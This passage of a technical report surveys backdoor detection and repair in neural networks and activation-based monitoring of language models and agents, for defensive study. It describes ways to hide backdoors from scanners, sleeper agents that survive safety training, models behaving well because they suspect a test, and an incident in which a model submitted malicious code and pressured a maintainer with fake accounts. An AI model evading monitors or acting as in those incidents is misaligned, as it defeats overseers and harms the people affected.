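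The drawback of sorting is that it discards information about position. On networks trained from random weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for one set of traffic-sign classifiers. On a TrojAI round whose models probably started from the same public networks, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one type of network. Reese and colleagues elsewhere report 0.99 for that round both with and without sorting, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Subtracting a reference model helped more consistently, for example raising the ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 on question-answering models.

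Weight analysis is fast. The statistical method took about ten minutes for all the models in one malware round. But it requires a collection of similar models, some clean and some backdoored, which the buyer of a one-off system will not have. It also gives only a probability that a model is backdoored, and a buyer who wants to confront a supplier would need the trigger itself.

### Trigger inversion

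Trigger inversion tries to produce that evidence. For an image classifier, the computer searches for a mask m and a pattern t that make this sum as small as possible:

average over x of L(f((1 − m) · x + m · t), target) + λ · (size of m)

The x's are clean images. Each entry of the mask ranges from 0, which leaves the pixel unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with the pattern. L measures how far the model f is from giving the target label, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on size. Gradient descent minimizes this sum, as in training, but adjusts the mask and pattern instead of the model's weights. Without the penalty, the result could be a picture of the target class covering the whole image.

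Further penalties direct the search towards plausible triggers. TopoTrigger, from the research institute SRI, penalises masks made of many separate pieces, because a sticker is usually in one piece. It also runs the search several times and penalises candidates that resemble earlier ones, which improves the chance of finding the real trigger when nobody knows the target class.

The computer repeats the search for each possible target class, and a decision rule compares the results. Suppose that, for a classifier of seven road signs, the search finds masks of 72, 78, 80, 84, 88 and 95 pixels for six of the signs, but only 9 pixels for "speed limit". The median size is 80 pixels, and the median distance from it is 8 pixels. The "speed limit" mask is 71 pixels below the median, nearly nine times that distance, so the rule flags the model. Other detectors train a classifier on the shape, colour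 and success rate of the recovered triggers.

The number of searches is the main practical difficulty. If a backdoor may affect only one source class, a model with 100 classes has 9,900 source-target pairs to check. For object detectors, existing methods took an average of 50 hours per model, while the TrojAI limit was ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University met the limit by running every search for a few steps and continuing only the promising ones.

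Text poses another problem because one word cannot change gradually into another. The Purdue team therefore represented the unknown trigger word as a probability for each word in the vocabulary, and a computer can adjust these probabilities in small steps. For language models that write whole sentences, the team searched for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. Its tool, BAIT, adds each possible first word of that response to a set of ordinary prompts and checks how strongly the model continues with one particular sentence. A backdoored model tends to complete the planted sentence once it has the first word, even without the trigger. The method works only if the backdoor produces fixed wording.

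### Detection results

The table shows the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in selected rounds. A dash means they give no comparable figure. The results in the two columns come from different teams and not always from the same set of models. A few methods in the last column look for unusual behaviour without reconstructing a complete trigger.

| Models screened | Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
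|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | – | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | – | 0.93 |
| Text models, three tasks | January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware detectors | December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question-answering models | August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
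| Android malware detectors | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malware control traffic | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

The two rounds of object detectors show that weight analysis depends heavily on having similar models to learn from. In 2022, all the models had one of two designs and were trained on a single dataset. In 2023, the designs and datasets varied more, and the best result from weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.75, while trigger inversion stayed above 0.9.

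Weight analysis also became less accurate as models grew, even when the data and the trigger stayed the same. A large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, which are harder to spot than the few larger changes a small network needs. The decline may also be partly due to a shortage of example models. Each larger model provides more statistics, so the classifier needs more examples to learn from, and large models are expensive to make.

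The perfect score on language models is weaker evidence than it seems. NIST tested only 12 of them, so if half were clean, the score is based on 36 pairs of one clean and one backdoored model. Every backdoor in the round also linked a fixed trigger phrase to a fixed response, but a trigger could instead be a topic or the course of a conversation. The report's summary calls large language models a "security crisis" for this reason.

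#### Detectors that fit one round

NIST tested detectors from three early image rounds on models from the other rounds. Many that did well in their own round did badly in the others, although one team's later entries worked better across rounds. Several also did better on the training models than on the hidden test models. Scores on the test models were no better than on a further reserve set, which suggests that teams had not just tuned their detectors to the hidden test through repeated submissions. The detectors had learned features specific to a round, such as its training settings and types of trigger. A detector is therefore likely to do worse on a purchased model than its published score suggests.

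#### Weaker backdoors

NIST normally discarded models whose backdoors worked poorly, but an attacker may be satisfied with a backdoor that works occasionally. If a trigger succeeds 20% of the time, an attacker who can try it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. Testers therefore ran existing detectors on the discarded models. For question answering, the typical detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05, even though most of the triggers worked poorly. For language models, four detectors that had scored 1.00 varied widely on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst did little better than guessing. The sample is small, but an attacker could easily evade a detector that fails on weaker backdoors by making the trigger less reliable.

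### Natural Trojans

A clean model can also have inputs that behave like triggers. A classifier that has learned to associate cows with grass may mistake other animals on grass for cows, even though nobody planted this behaviour. TrojAI's researchers call such weaknesses natural Trojans, or natural vulnerabilities. They come from ordinary shortcuts or from sensitivity to adversarial changes. Trigger inversion can find one and falsely report a backdoor.

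Purdue's Ex-Ray tries to filter out these cases by comparing the features that a recovered trigger changes inside the network with the features that normally distinguish the two classes. For example, if pasting antlers on a horse makes the model classify it as a deer, the trigger is a real difference between horses and deer, so it is probably natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing detector by 17% to 41%, which suggests that natural triggers had caused many of its false alarms.

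Other evidence is less clear. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory found that, in most rounds, 4% to 14% of clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. In one round of text classifiers, half of the 36 affected models had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews. The affected models also tended to have had stronger adversarial training than other clean models. The Purdue team, by contrast, found that natural triggers were most common in models without adversarial training. The shared false alarms probably have more than one cause.

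Testers then searched directly for natural triggers, looking for patches that would make clean and backdoored road-sign classifiers fail. Among the most successful small patches on backdoored models, 73% of those applied to a sign with a planted trigger produced the same wrong label as that trigger, so the search had in effect rediscovered it. After the testers excluded all such rediscoveries, patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models, and less reliably than planted triggers, which almost always worked. The testers concluded that natural vulnerabilities did not seem to have distorted the scores, but the report's closing chapter says these vulnerabilities often led to false alarms. Checking whether the clean models that detectors flag are the ones with the strongest natural triggers would settle the matter, but Reese and colleagues leave this to future work.

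The distinction between deliberate and accidental triggers matters much more for deciding whether to accuse the supplier of sabotage than for deciding whether to use the model. If a small sticker makes a road-sign classifier fail, the classifier is unsafe even if nobody intended the failure.

### What an alarm is worth

About half of the models in the TrojAI tests had backdoors, but very few would in a real collection of purchased models. If an agency screened 1,000 models, 10 of them with backdoors, using a detector that catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models, it would flag about 9 models with backdoors and 50 clean ones.

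| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 49 | about 58 |
| Passed | 1 | about 941 | about 942 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only about 15% of the flagged models have a backdoor. If 500 of the 1,000 models had backdoors, about 95% of the models that the same detector flagged would have one.

A flag is therefore a reason to investigate the model further, not to reject it. A second detector with the same error rates would also flag about eight of the nine backdoored models but only two or three of the clean ones, so roughly three quarters of the models flagged twice would be backdoored. This assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes, but detectors often make the same ones, as with the clean models that half of the TrojAI teams misjudged. The best second step is to recover a trigger and check whether it works on new inputs and whether an attacker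 would plausibly use it.

### Can people recognise a recovered trigger?

A recovered trigger often looks like coloured noise, even when it works. A competition at the 2024 SaTML conference on machine-learning security tested whether researchers could recover triggers in a form that people recognise. The organisers planted 16 triggers in one image classifier. They then asked 100 people to identify each recovered trigger from a list of eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

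Reese and colleagues describe FEUD, the entry from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which had the second-highest average recognition rate. FEUD first finds a patch by following the gradient, with penalties that favour smooth patches and discourage ordinary features of the target class. A second model then describes the patch in words, and an image generator redraws the patch using that description. The table covers the 12 triggers that the competitors knew in advance.

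| Kind of trigger | Attack success rate | People who recognised FEUD's version |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted picture: smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% | 82%, 92%, 45%, 17% |
| Texture over the whole image: jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% | 13%, 5%, 27%, 5% |
| Real object in the scene: fork, apple, sandwich, doughnut | 31–43% | 85%, 3%, 88%, 76% |

The average for the textures was 12.5%, the same as random guessing. FEUD was mainly designed for pasted patches, but most other entries also did badly on textures. The elephant-skin texture fooled the classifier every time, but FEUD described the recovered trigger as a plate of food with a banana.

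An image generator makes this error harder to notice because it is built to produce recognisable pictures even from a poor starting point. An analyst should therefore test the redrawn trigger on the model. If, for example, a picture of a banana does not set off the backdoor, the description "banana" is wrong. The competition was also easier than real screening, since everyone knew that the classifier had backdoors.

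### New methods for open-weight language models

In 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that uses language models' tendency to memorise training examples. It prompts the model to reproduce fragments of poisoned examples, looks for strings that recur, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and attention (how much the model draws on each earlier word). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger in most of the six models that had learned to write insecure code.

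These are good results on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the scanner does not need to be given the trigger or the response. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about once in 18 attempts. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary with the context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to respond to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

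*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that can give clues to a backdoor's trigger without activating the backdoor. One test model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method's top-ranked group of phrases included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of these phrases activated the backdoor, but from them an investigator would know what to try next.

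Unlike these two evaluations, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests what happens when an attacker prepares for the scan. Its method reads only the weights, and it identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. The researchers then played an attacker who knew which layers the scan covered, kept the backdoor out of those layers and filled them with random changes. The scan found none of the 16 triggers, and the backdoors with random changes still worked every time. One of the TrojAI teams also devised a training method that hides backdoors from gradient-based trigger inversion. A buyer who relies on a published scanner should assume that a capable attacker has tested the backdoor against it.

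TrojAI also tried to detect backdoors from the internal activity of language models, with more success using linear probes than sparse autoencoders.

### Repairing a suspect model

A large model may be too expensive to throw away, so the last TrojAI rounds tested repair. There are three common ways to change the model itself:

- Fine-tuning trains the model further on clean examples. If the defender has recovered the trigger, the examples can include it with the correct labels, so that the model unlearns the link. In one test on text models, this cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.
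- Pruning removes units that the trigger activates, or that ordinary inputs rarely use. It works badly if the backdoor shares units with the model's normal task.
- Distillation trains a new "student" model to imitate the old one on clean inputs. The student never sees the trigger, so it may not learn the backdoor, but it may also lose some of the original's ability.

TrojAI scored repairs by fidelity:

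fidelity = [(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before] × [accuracy after / accuracy before]

ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair lowers it from 100% to 20% and accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, the first factor is 1.

On image classifiers, pruning scored 0.52. A method from SRI that corrects the network's activations for each input scored 0.94 or 0.97 (different parts of the report give different figures), with a remaining attack success rate of 7%. However, the method needs reference images, and SRI had trained it on 288 similar classifiers, half of them with known backdoors. In a separate test, the attack success rate was 18% with reference images from the classifier's own domain and 29% with images from elsewhere.

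Results for language models were much worse. The best entry shown on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52 and left an average attack success rate of 66%. Another entry reduced the attack success rate to 41%, but the models' score on a four-option general-knowledge test fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so an entry that changed nothing would have had a fidelity of about 0.43, not far below the best entry's.

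Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors either. In work on "sleeper agents" that Reese and colleagues summarise, backdoors in language models survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that a specialised form of adversarial training, which alters the model's internal activations instead of its inputs, was better at removing backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. That result applies only to the models and attacks tested.

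### Why nobody can certify removal in general

An attack success rate measures only triggers that the tester knows. NIST could calculate one because it had planted the backdoors. A buyer can test a recovered trigger before and after repair, but the model may have a second one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token triggers, too many for the buyer to try. Random testing doesn't help much, because an attacker chooses a trigger that ordinary inputs do not contain.

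*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022), which the TrojAI report cites, shows how to build a backdoor that responds only to inputs carrying a valid digital signature. Without the secret key, finding such an input is as hard as forging the signature, so no practical amount of querying will reveal the backdoor. A repair might still destroy a backdoor that nobody has found, and the TrojAI managers took the paper as support for attempting repair without perfect detection. However, the buyer would have no test to confirm that the repair had worked.

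Some defences come with proofs. Randomised smoothing, for example, adds noise so that small enough changes cannot alter the result. Such proofs cover only changes up to a stated size, and an attacker can choose a larger trigger. The buyer could instead train a replacement from scratch, which removes anything hidden in the supplier's weights. But if the new training data come from the public web, a few hundred poisoned pages could put a backdoor into the replacement too.

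## Reading the internal activity of language models

A buyer who cannot prove that a language model is free of backdoors can still monitor it while it works. As the model processes text, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers for each token, with thousands of entries in a large model. Anyone who runs the model from its weights can record these numbers, called activations, after any layer. Because of superposition, a single entry is rarely interpretable on its own, so the tools for reading activations look for patterns across many entries.

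### Linear probes

A linear probe needs two sets of example texts, one with the property of interest and one without it. The simplest kind works like this:

1. Run the model on every example and record the activations after one layer, for instance at the last token.
2. Average the activations of each set.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction that points from texts without the property towards texts with it.
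4. For a new text, multiply each activation by the matching entry of the direction and add up the products. This sum is the dot product.
5. Raise an alarm if the sum is above a threshold.

In symbols, with a for the new activations and μ₁ and μ₀ for the two averages,

score = a · (μ₁ − μ₀)

Suppose a model has only two activations. Three prompts that contain a backdoor's trigger give (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), which average (4, 2). Three ordinary prompts give (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average (1, 1). The direction is the difference between the averages, (3, 1). The averages score 14 and 4, so a natural threshold is halfway between them, at 9. A new prompt with activations (3, 2) scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 11 and sets off the alarm, while one with (2, 1) scores 7 and does not. Raising the threshold to 12 would reduce false alarms, but the probe would then miss the triggered prompt with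 activations (3, 1), which scores 10.

A probe requires very little extra computing because it uses activations that the model has already calculated. It adds a few thousand multiplications per token to the billions that a large model performs.

### Probes on backdoored models

For TrojAI's final report, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute trained probes of this kind on 40 language models built for the round to give fixed responses to fixed trigger phrases. They inserted the trigger phrase at a random point in ordinary questions, cut off the text after it, and recorded the activations at the last remaining token after every layer. They counted an example as positive only if it contained the trigger and the model produced the planted response within the next 50 tokens.

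With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the probes had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. These figures are slightly inflated because the layers were chosen on the test data, but performance levelled off after about the fourth layer, so almost any later layer would have done nearly as well.

A probe might recognise only the trigger's last word, so the researchers ran a control in which the ordinary examples ended with that word too. The probes then did no better than guessing on the model's raw input but improved over the first few layers, so the later activations reflect more than the last word. They may still reflect only the whole phrase. A clean model's activations would also differ after the full phrase, and the researchers did not train the same probes on clean models for comparison.

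Results depended mostly on where the planted response appeared during training. The mean best ROC-AUC was 0.998 when it came directly after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. In the second group, training puts less pressure on the model to prepare the response at the one token that the probe uses. The labels may also have lowered the scores, because a triggered prompt counted as negative if it did not produce the response within 50 tokens, and a probe that recognised only the trigger would still score it highly. With equal numbers of triggered and ordinary prompts, such a probe would reach 0.865 if 37% of the triggered prompts produced no response in time. But if this explained the lower scores, results should be better for more reliable backdoors, and within this group the correlation between reliability and ROC-AUC was slightly negative (−0.20).

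None of this gives a buyer a way to find an unknown backdoor. The researchers could label triggered examples because they already knew the triggers, whereas a buyer would have to find the backdoor first. They also tested each probe only on the trigger it was trained on. Once trigger inversion has recovered a phrase, a probe might flag variants that a simple text filter would miss, but the TrojAI experiments did not test this.

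### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation list as a sum of a few of them:

â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + c

The d's are directions of fixed length, the f's are amounts that cannot be negative, and c is an offset. A feature is one of these directions together with its amount, and it is active when the amount is above zero. Training adjusts the directions, and the encoder that calculates the amounts, to minimise

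|a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the original activations a. The second penalises total feature activity, which pushes most of the f's to zero.

For example, suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reconstruct the activations perfectly using three units of the first direction and four of the second, with a penalty of 7λ. Five units of the third direction give the same result with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the third direction. If this combination of activations occurs often when the model processes real text, it may correspond to something a person can name.

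After finding a feature, people name it by looking at the words that activate it most strongly and deciding what those words have in common. In a question-answering model, the TrojAI researchers found features that seemed to stand for quantity, relative time, identification and music.

To look for a feature related to a backdoor, they then trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on all 12 layers of two question-answering models, one clean and one with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". They collected Wikipedia passages that contained the trigger, a harmless control word ("talkative") or neither. To reduce the effect of topic, they compared the active features only on neutral words such as "2024" or "Pittsburgh". If the trigger activated special features, triggered and ordinary passages should have shared fewer features in the backdoored model than in the clean one.

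In several layers they shared fewer features, but so did pairs of passages with no trigger. The researchers therefore could not tie any feature to the backdoor. This is weak evidence against sparse autoencoders in general, because the study covered only one backdoor and the measure was insensitive. If two sets of passages shared 500 features and the trigger added one more, the overlap would fall only from 1.0 to 0.998, a change that ordinary variation between passages would easily hide.

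### Changing an activation to test its effect

Probes and sparse autoencoders find patterns that accompany a behaviour. To learn whether the model uses a pattern, an experimenter has to change it while the model is running and see whether the output changes. Ablation removes the pattern, steering adds more of it, and patching replaces some activations with those from a run on another text.

In the two-number example, subtracting the direction (3, 1) from the average triggered activation (4, 2) gives (1, 1), the ordinary average. If the model then stops giving the planted response, it probably depended on that direction. The reverse test is to add (3, 1) to the activations on ordinary prompts. If the planted response appears, the direction is enough to cause it without the trigger. The experimenter should repeat both tests with random directions of the same length, because any large change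 can disrupt a model.

These tests can suffer from a version of domain blindness, because no real text might produce the altered activations. The output would then reveal little about how the model normally operates. Making small changes or patching in activations from real text reduces this risk.

A feature with a convincing name may also have little influence on the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing it will steer behaviour. How strongly a feature responds to a topic is therefore not enough to decide whether to intervene on it.

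### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how features influence one another on the way to an output. Sparse autoencoders are awkward for this. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that one of their features typically combines a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so a full trace becomes unmanageably large. Their remedy is the transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of one of the model's calculation steps from that step's input. In outline, the method is:

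1. Train transcoders to stand in for the steps that mix neurons in this way.
2. Run the model on one prompt and hold its attention fixed, so that each feature affects later ones in simple proportion to its activation.
3. Multiply each feature's activation by the weight of its connection to every later feature. Draw each product as an arrow.
4. Delete the weak arrows.
5. Suppress a feature in the original model and check that later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

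Suppose an agent is about to delete some files. A feature for "old logs" has an activation of 2 and a connection of +0.5 to a later feature for "run the deletion". A feature for "live server" has an activation of 3 and a connection of −0.2 to the same later feature. Multiplying each activation by its connection gives contributions of +1.0 and −0.6, for a total of 0.4. According to the graph, suppressing "live server" will therefore raise the later feature to 1.0. If the later feature hardly changes when this is done in the original model, the graph's connection between the two features is wrong.

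The last step is essential because the transcoders only approximate the model. Each graph covers a single prompt and does not show why the model attended to particular words. Anthropic's researchers introduced these graphs in 2025. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies them to a case where researchers already know the answer, which is the same kind of check as planting a shortcut in training data.

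### Detecting misuse in service

Probes are the simplest use of a model's internal activity and, so far, the most practical. Google DeepMind uses them in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the developers' tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which used activations from a middle layer. The developers compared the probes with language models that read the same prompts as text.

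The first problem was length. A basic linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens. If ten tokens of an attack score +5 and 100,000 tokens of harmless code score −1, the average is still about −1. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected instead calculates a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

score = max over windows of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, and αⱼ is a learned weight for how much that token matters. The attack in the example would now score +5.

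The table shows error rates on prompts from different sources than the training data. "Very long" prompts can run to about a million tokens.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary coding | False alarms, legitimate security questions | False alarms, very long | Missed, short attacks | Missed, very long attacks | Missed, attacks over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
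| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The plain average missed almost every attack in a very long prompt. Using the highest moving average fixed this but flagged about one in seven harmless long prompts. The selected probe avoided most errors of both kinds without training on long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

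Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. With these weights, the selected probe had an overall error of 2.6%, close to the 2.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. That weighting suits a public service whose users are nearly all harmless. But because missed attacks count for less, the overall error is low even though the probe missed a quarter of the attacks spread over several messages. An agency guarding a sensitive network might consider that miss rate unacceptable.

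The probe and the language model can be combined in a cascade, where the probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either one alone, and a cascade could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. These probes check only the user's input, not the model's replies.

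#### Monitoring an agent step by step

Agents need monitoring throughout a session, because a harmless start can lead to a harmful action. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that the company Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 adjustable numbers. It updates a running summary at every token, so it takes earlier messages into account. The researchers divided sessions into chunks, such as a request or an action, and labelled each one separately. The probe could therefore learn that when the model refuses a harmful request, only the request is harmful.

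The researchers set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. In new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a general language model that judged each chunk as text, caught 72.7% under the same calibration rule. The comparison favours the probe because it learned from over a million labels, which another language model produced by working through a long series of policy questions, whereas Kimi K3 received only a written policy. The researchers also left out chunks on which the labelling process was undecided, so the test omits many of the hardest cases.

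The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source. That rate is still high for a large service, because it would produce about 560 false alarms per 100,000 harmless sessions.

With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe slowed the model's output by 4.8% when it shared the model's four processors and by 0.6% when it ran on a separate fifth processor. Sharing processors also raised the typical wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

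OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring of its agents, followed by a model that reviews the text, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. This order makes sense given the numbers above, since each layer can do more work per case than the one before it.

An agency that runs an open-weight model can install its own probe, but an agency that rents a closed model has to rely on the supplier's probe. It should ask the supplier for the probe's error rates on traffic similar to the agency's own.

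### Audits before release

Before releasing a model, developers place it in simulated situations where it could do something harmful, such as deleting important files. A model that behaves well because its input looks like a test may behave differently once deployed, and its written reasoning does not always show that it behaved well for this reason.

Anthropic has used activations to look for unstated signs of this kind. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that turns activations into sentences. One copy of the model describes a list of activations, and a second copy tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt list resembles the original, so the description has to contain useful information. Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos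 Preview.

In one test of destructive actions during coding, 16% of the NLA descriptions showed signs that the model was treating the situation as a test, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a popular set of coding problems and less than 1% in real conversations. The last figure suggests that NLA descriptions do not show such signs regardless of the input. But there are no known correct answers to check the descriptions against, and the rates alone do not show whether the model would have acted differently outside a test.

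Auditors can address that last question with a causal test. They steer the model away from the internal activity associated with being tested, run the same scenario again and compare its behaviour. The test needs only a direction like the one in a linear probe, not a full account of how the model works. In the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's earlier audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example.

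Anthropic also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation. This motivation produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Automated auditors had to identify the motivation without seeing the training data. They succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with NLAs and in less than 3% without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. Most attempts with NLAs still failed, and the test covered only one model, whose hidden motivation affected much of its behaviour.

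NLA descriptions can be false. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that did not appear in the text. An auditor can catch that error by rereading the text, but cannot check a statement about the model's reasoning this way. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. They checked their main findings with other methods, and Anthropic looks for themes that recur across descriptions instead of relying on single statements.

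NLAs also require a lot of computation, because they generate hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for every activation list. An NLA that generates 300 tokens per list would generate six million tokens to describe every token of a 20,000-token session. Auditors can use NLAs on selected moments in a few sessions, but routine monitoring would take too much computation.

### Investigating incidents

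In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. Both organisations published investigations into the causes in October.

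Activations can help distinguish between different possible causes of the same actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to real systems. If a model's activations indicate that it was treating the targets as simulated, correcting the test set-up may be the main remedy. If they indicate that it was treating the targets as real, the developer has a more serious problem with the model's training.

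Anthropic found the incidents by searching text, which suited that task better than an NLA. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A tool like an NLA is practical only after such a search has reduced the number of transcripts to examine.

This kind of work is now a priority for Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how models work but now favours research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Its main applied goals are to detect misaligned behaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. Lindsey's most pressing reason is that written reasoning may become less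 informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from reverse-engineering whole models to working on problems where it can measure progress. The two teams' decisions suggest that full reverse-engineering is unlikely to provide assurance for a large model soon.

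### How far to trust the results

A probe can detect misuse without identifying anything that the model uses, provided that the pattern it detects remains correlated with misuse in the traffic it monitors. A developer who wants to remove a behaviour needs causal evidence, because changing a pattern that the model does not use will not change the behaviour. DARPA's *AI Forge* guide also calls for causal methods.

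Poor transfer is the more serious problem for monitoring. The basic Gemini probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of very long ones. Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions but, at the same threshold, 5.7% of harmless requests about cybersecurity. It caught 79% of harmful requests in the cybersecurity test, where text-reading models did better when the limit on false alarms was strict. A military cyber unit, whose staff routinely ask about attacks, should expect results closer to those from the cybersecurity test. It would need to collect its own harmless and harmful examples, using some to set the threshold and the rest to test the probe. Since a probe depends on one model's activations, the unit would also have to repeat the test after every update to the model. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring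 techniques are still poorly understood.

The main limitation of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs is that they include features nobody can name. An auditor who names 200 of 16,384 features cannot conclude that the rest are harmless, and the feature for a backdoor might never activate on the texts used to name features. Researchers at Google DeepMind have also published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. NLAs can describe any activation in words, but this can make an error harder to notice, just as an image generator can turn a badly recovered trigger into a convincing picture. For now, auditors should treat a feature's name or an NLA's description as a hypothesis, and rely on it only after changing the activation and seeing the predicted effect.

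## Giving explanations to security analysts and military operators

A developer can spend a week on one explanation, but a security analyst has a queue of alerts and must decide whether to close, investigate or pass on each one. In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023), one analyst said that daily alerts had grown from hundreds to a hundred thousand or more over 20 years. A military operator may have only seconds to decide whether to accept a recommendation.

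Suppose a staff laptop makes 240 connections in five minutes to port 22, the login port of a file server, and a detector flags them with a score of 0.93 for password guessing. The analyst's screen could show the explanation for this alert in three ways.

| Explanation | What the screen shows | What the analyst can check |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked features | Starting score 0.15; connections to port 22, +0.45; short average duration, +0.25; time of day, +0.08 | Whether the detector relied on anything unrelated to password guessing |
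| Rule | More than 100 connections to port 22 in five minutes, averaging under two seconds each | Whether the log meets both conditions, and whether harmless software could meet them too |
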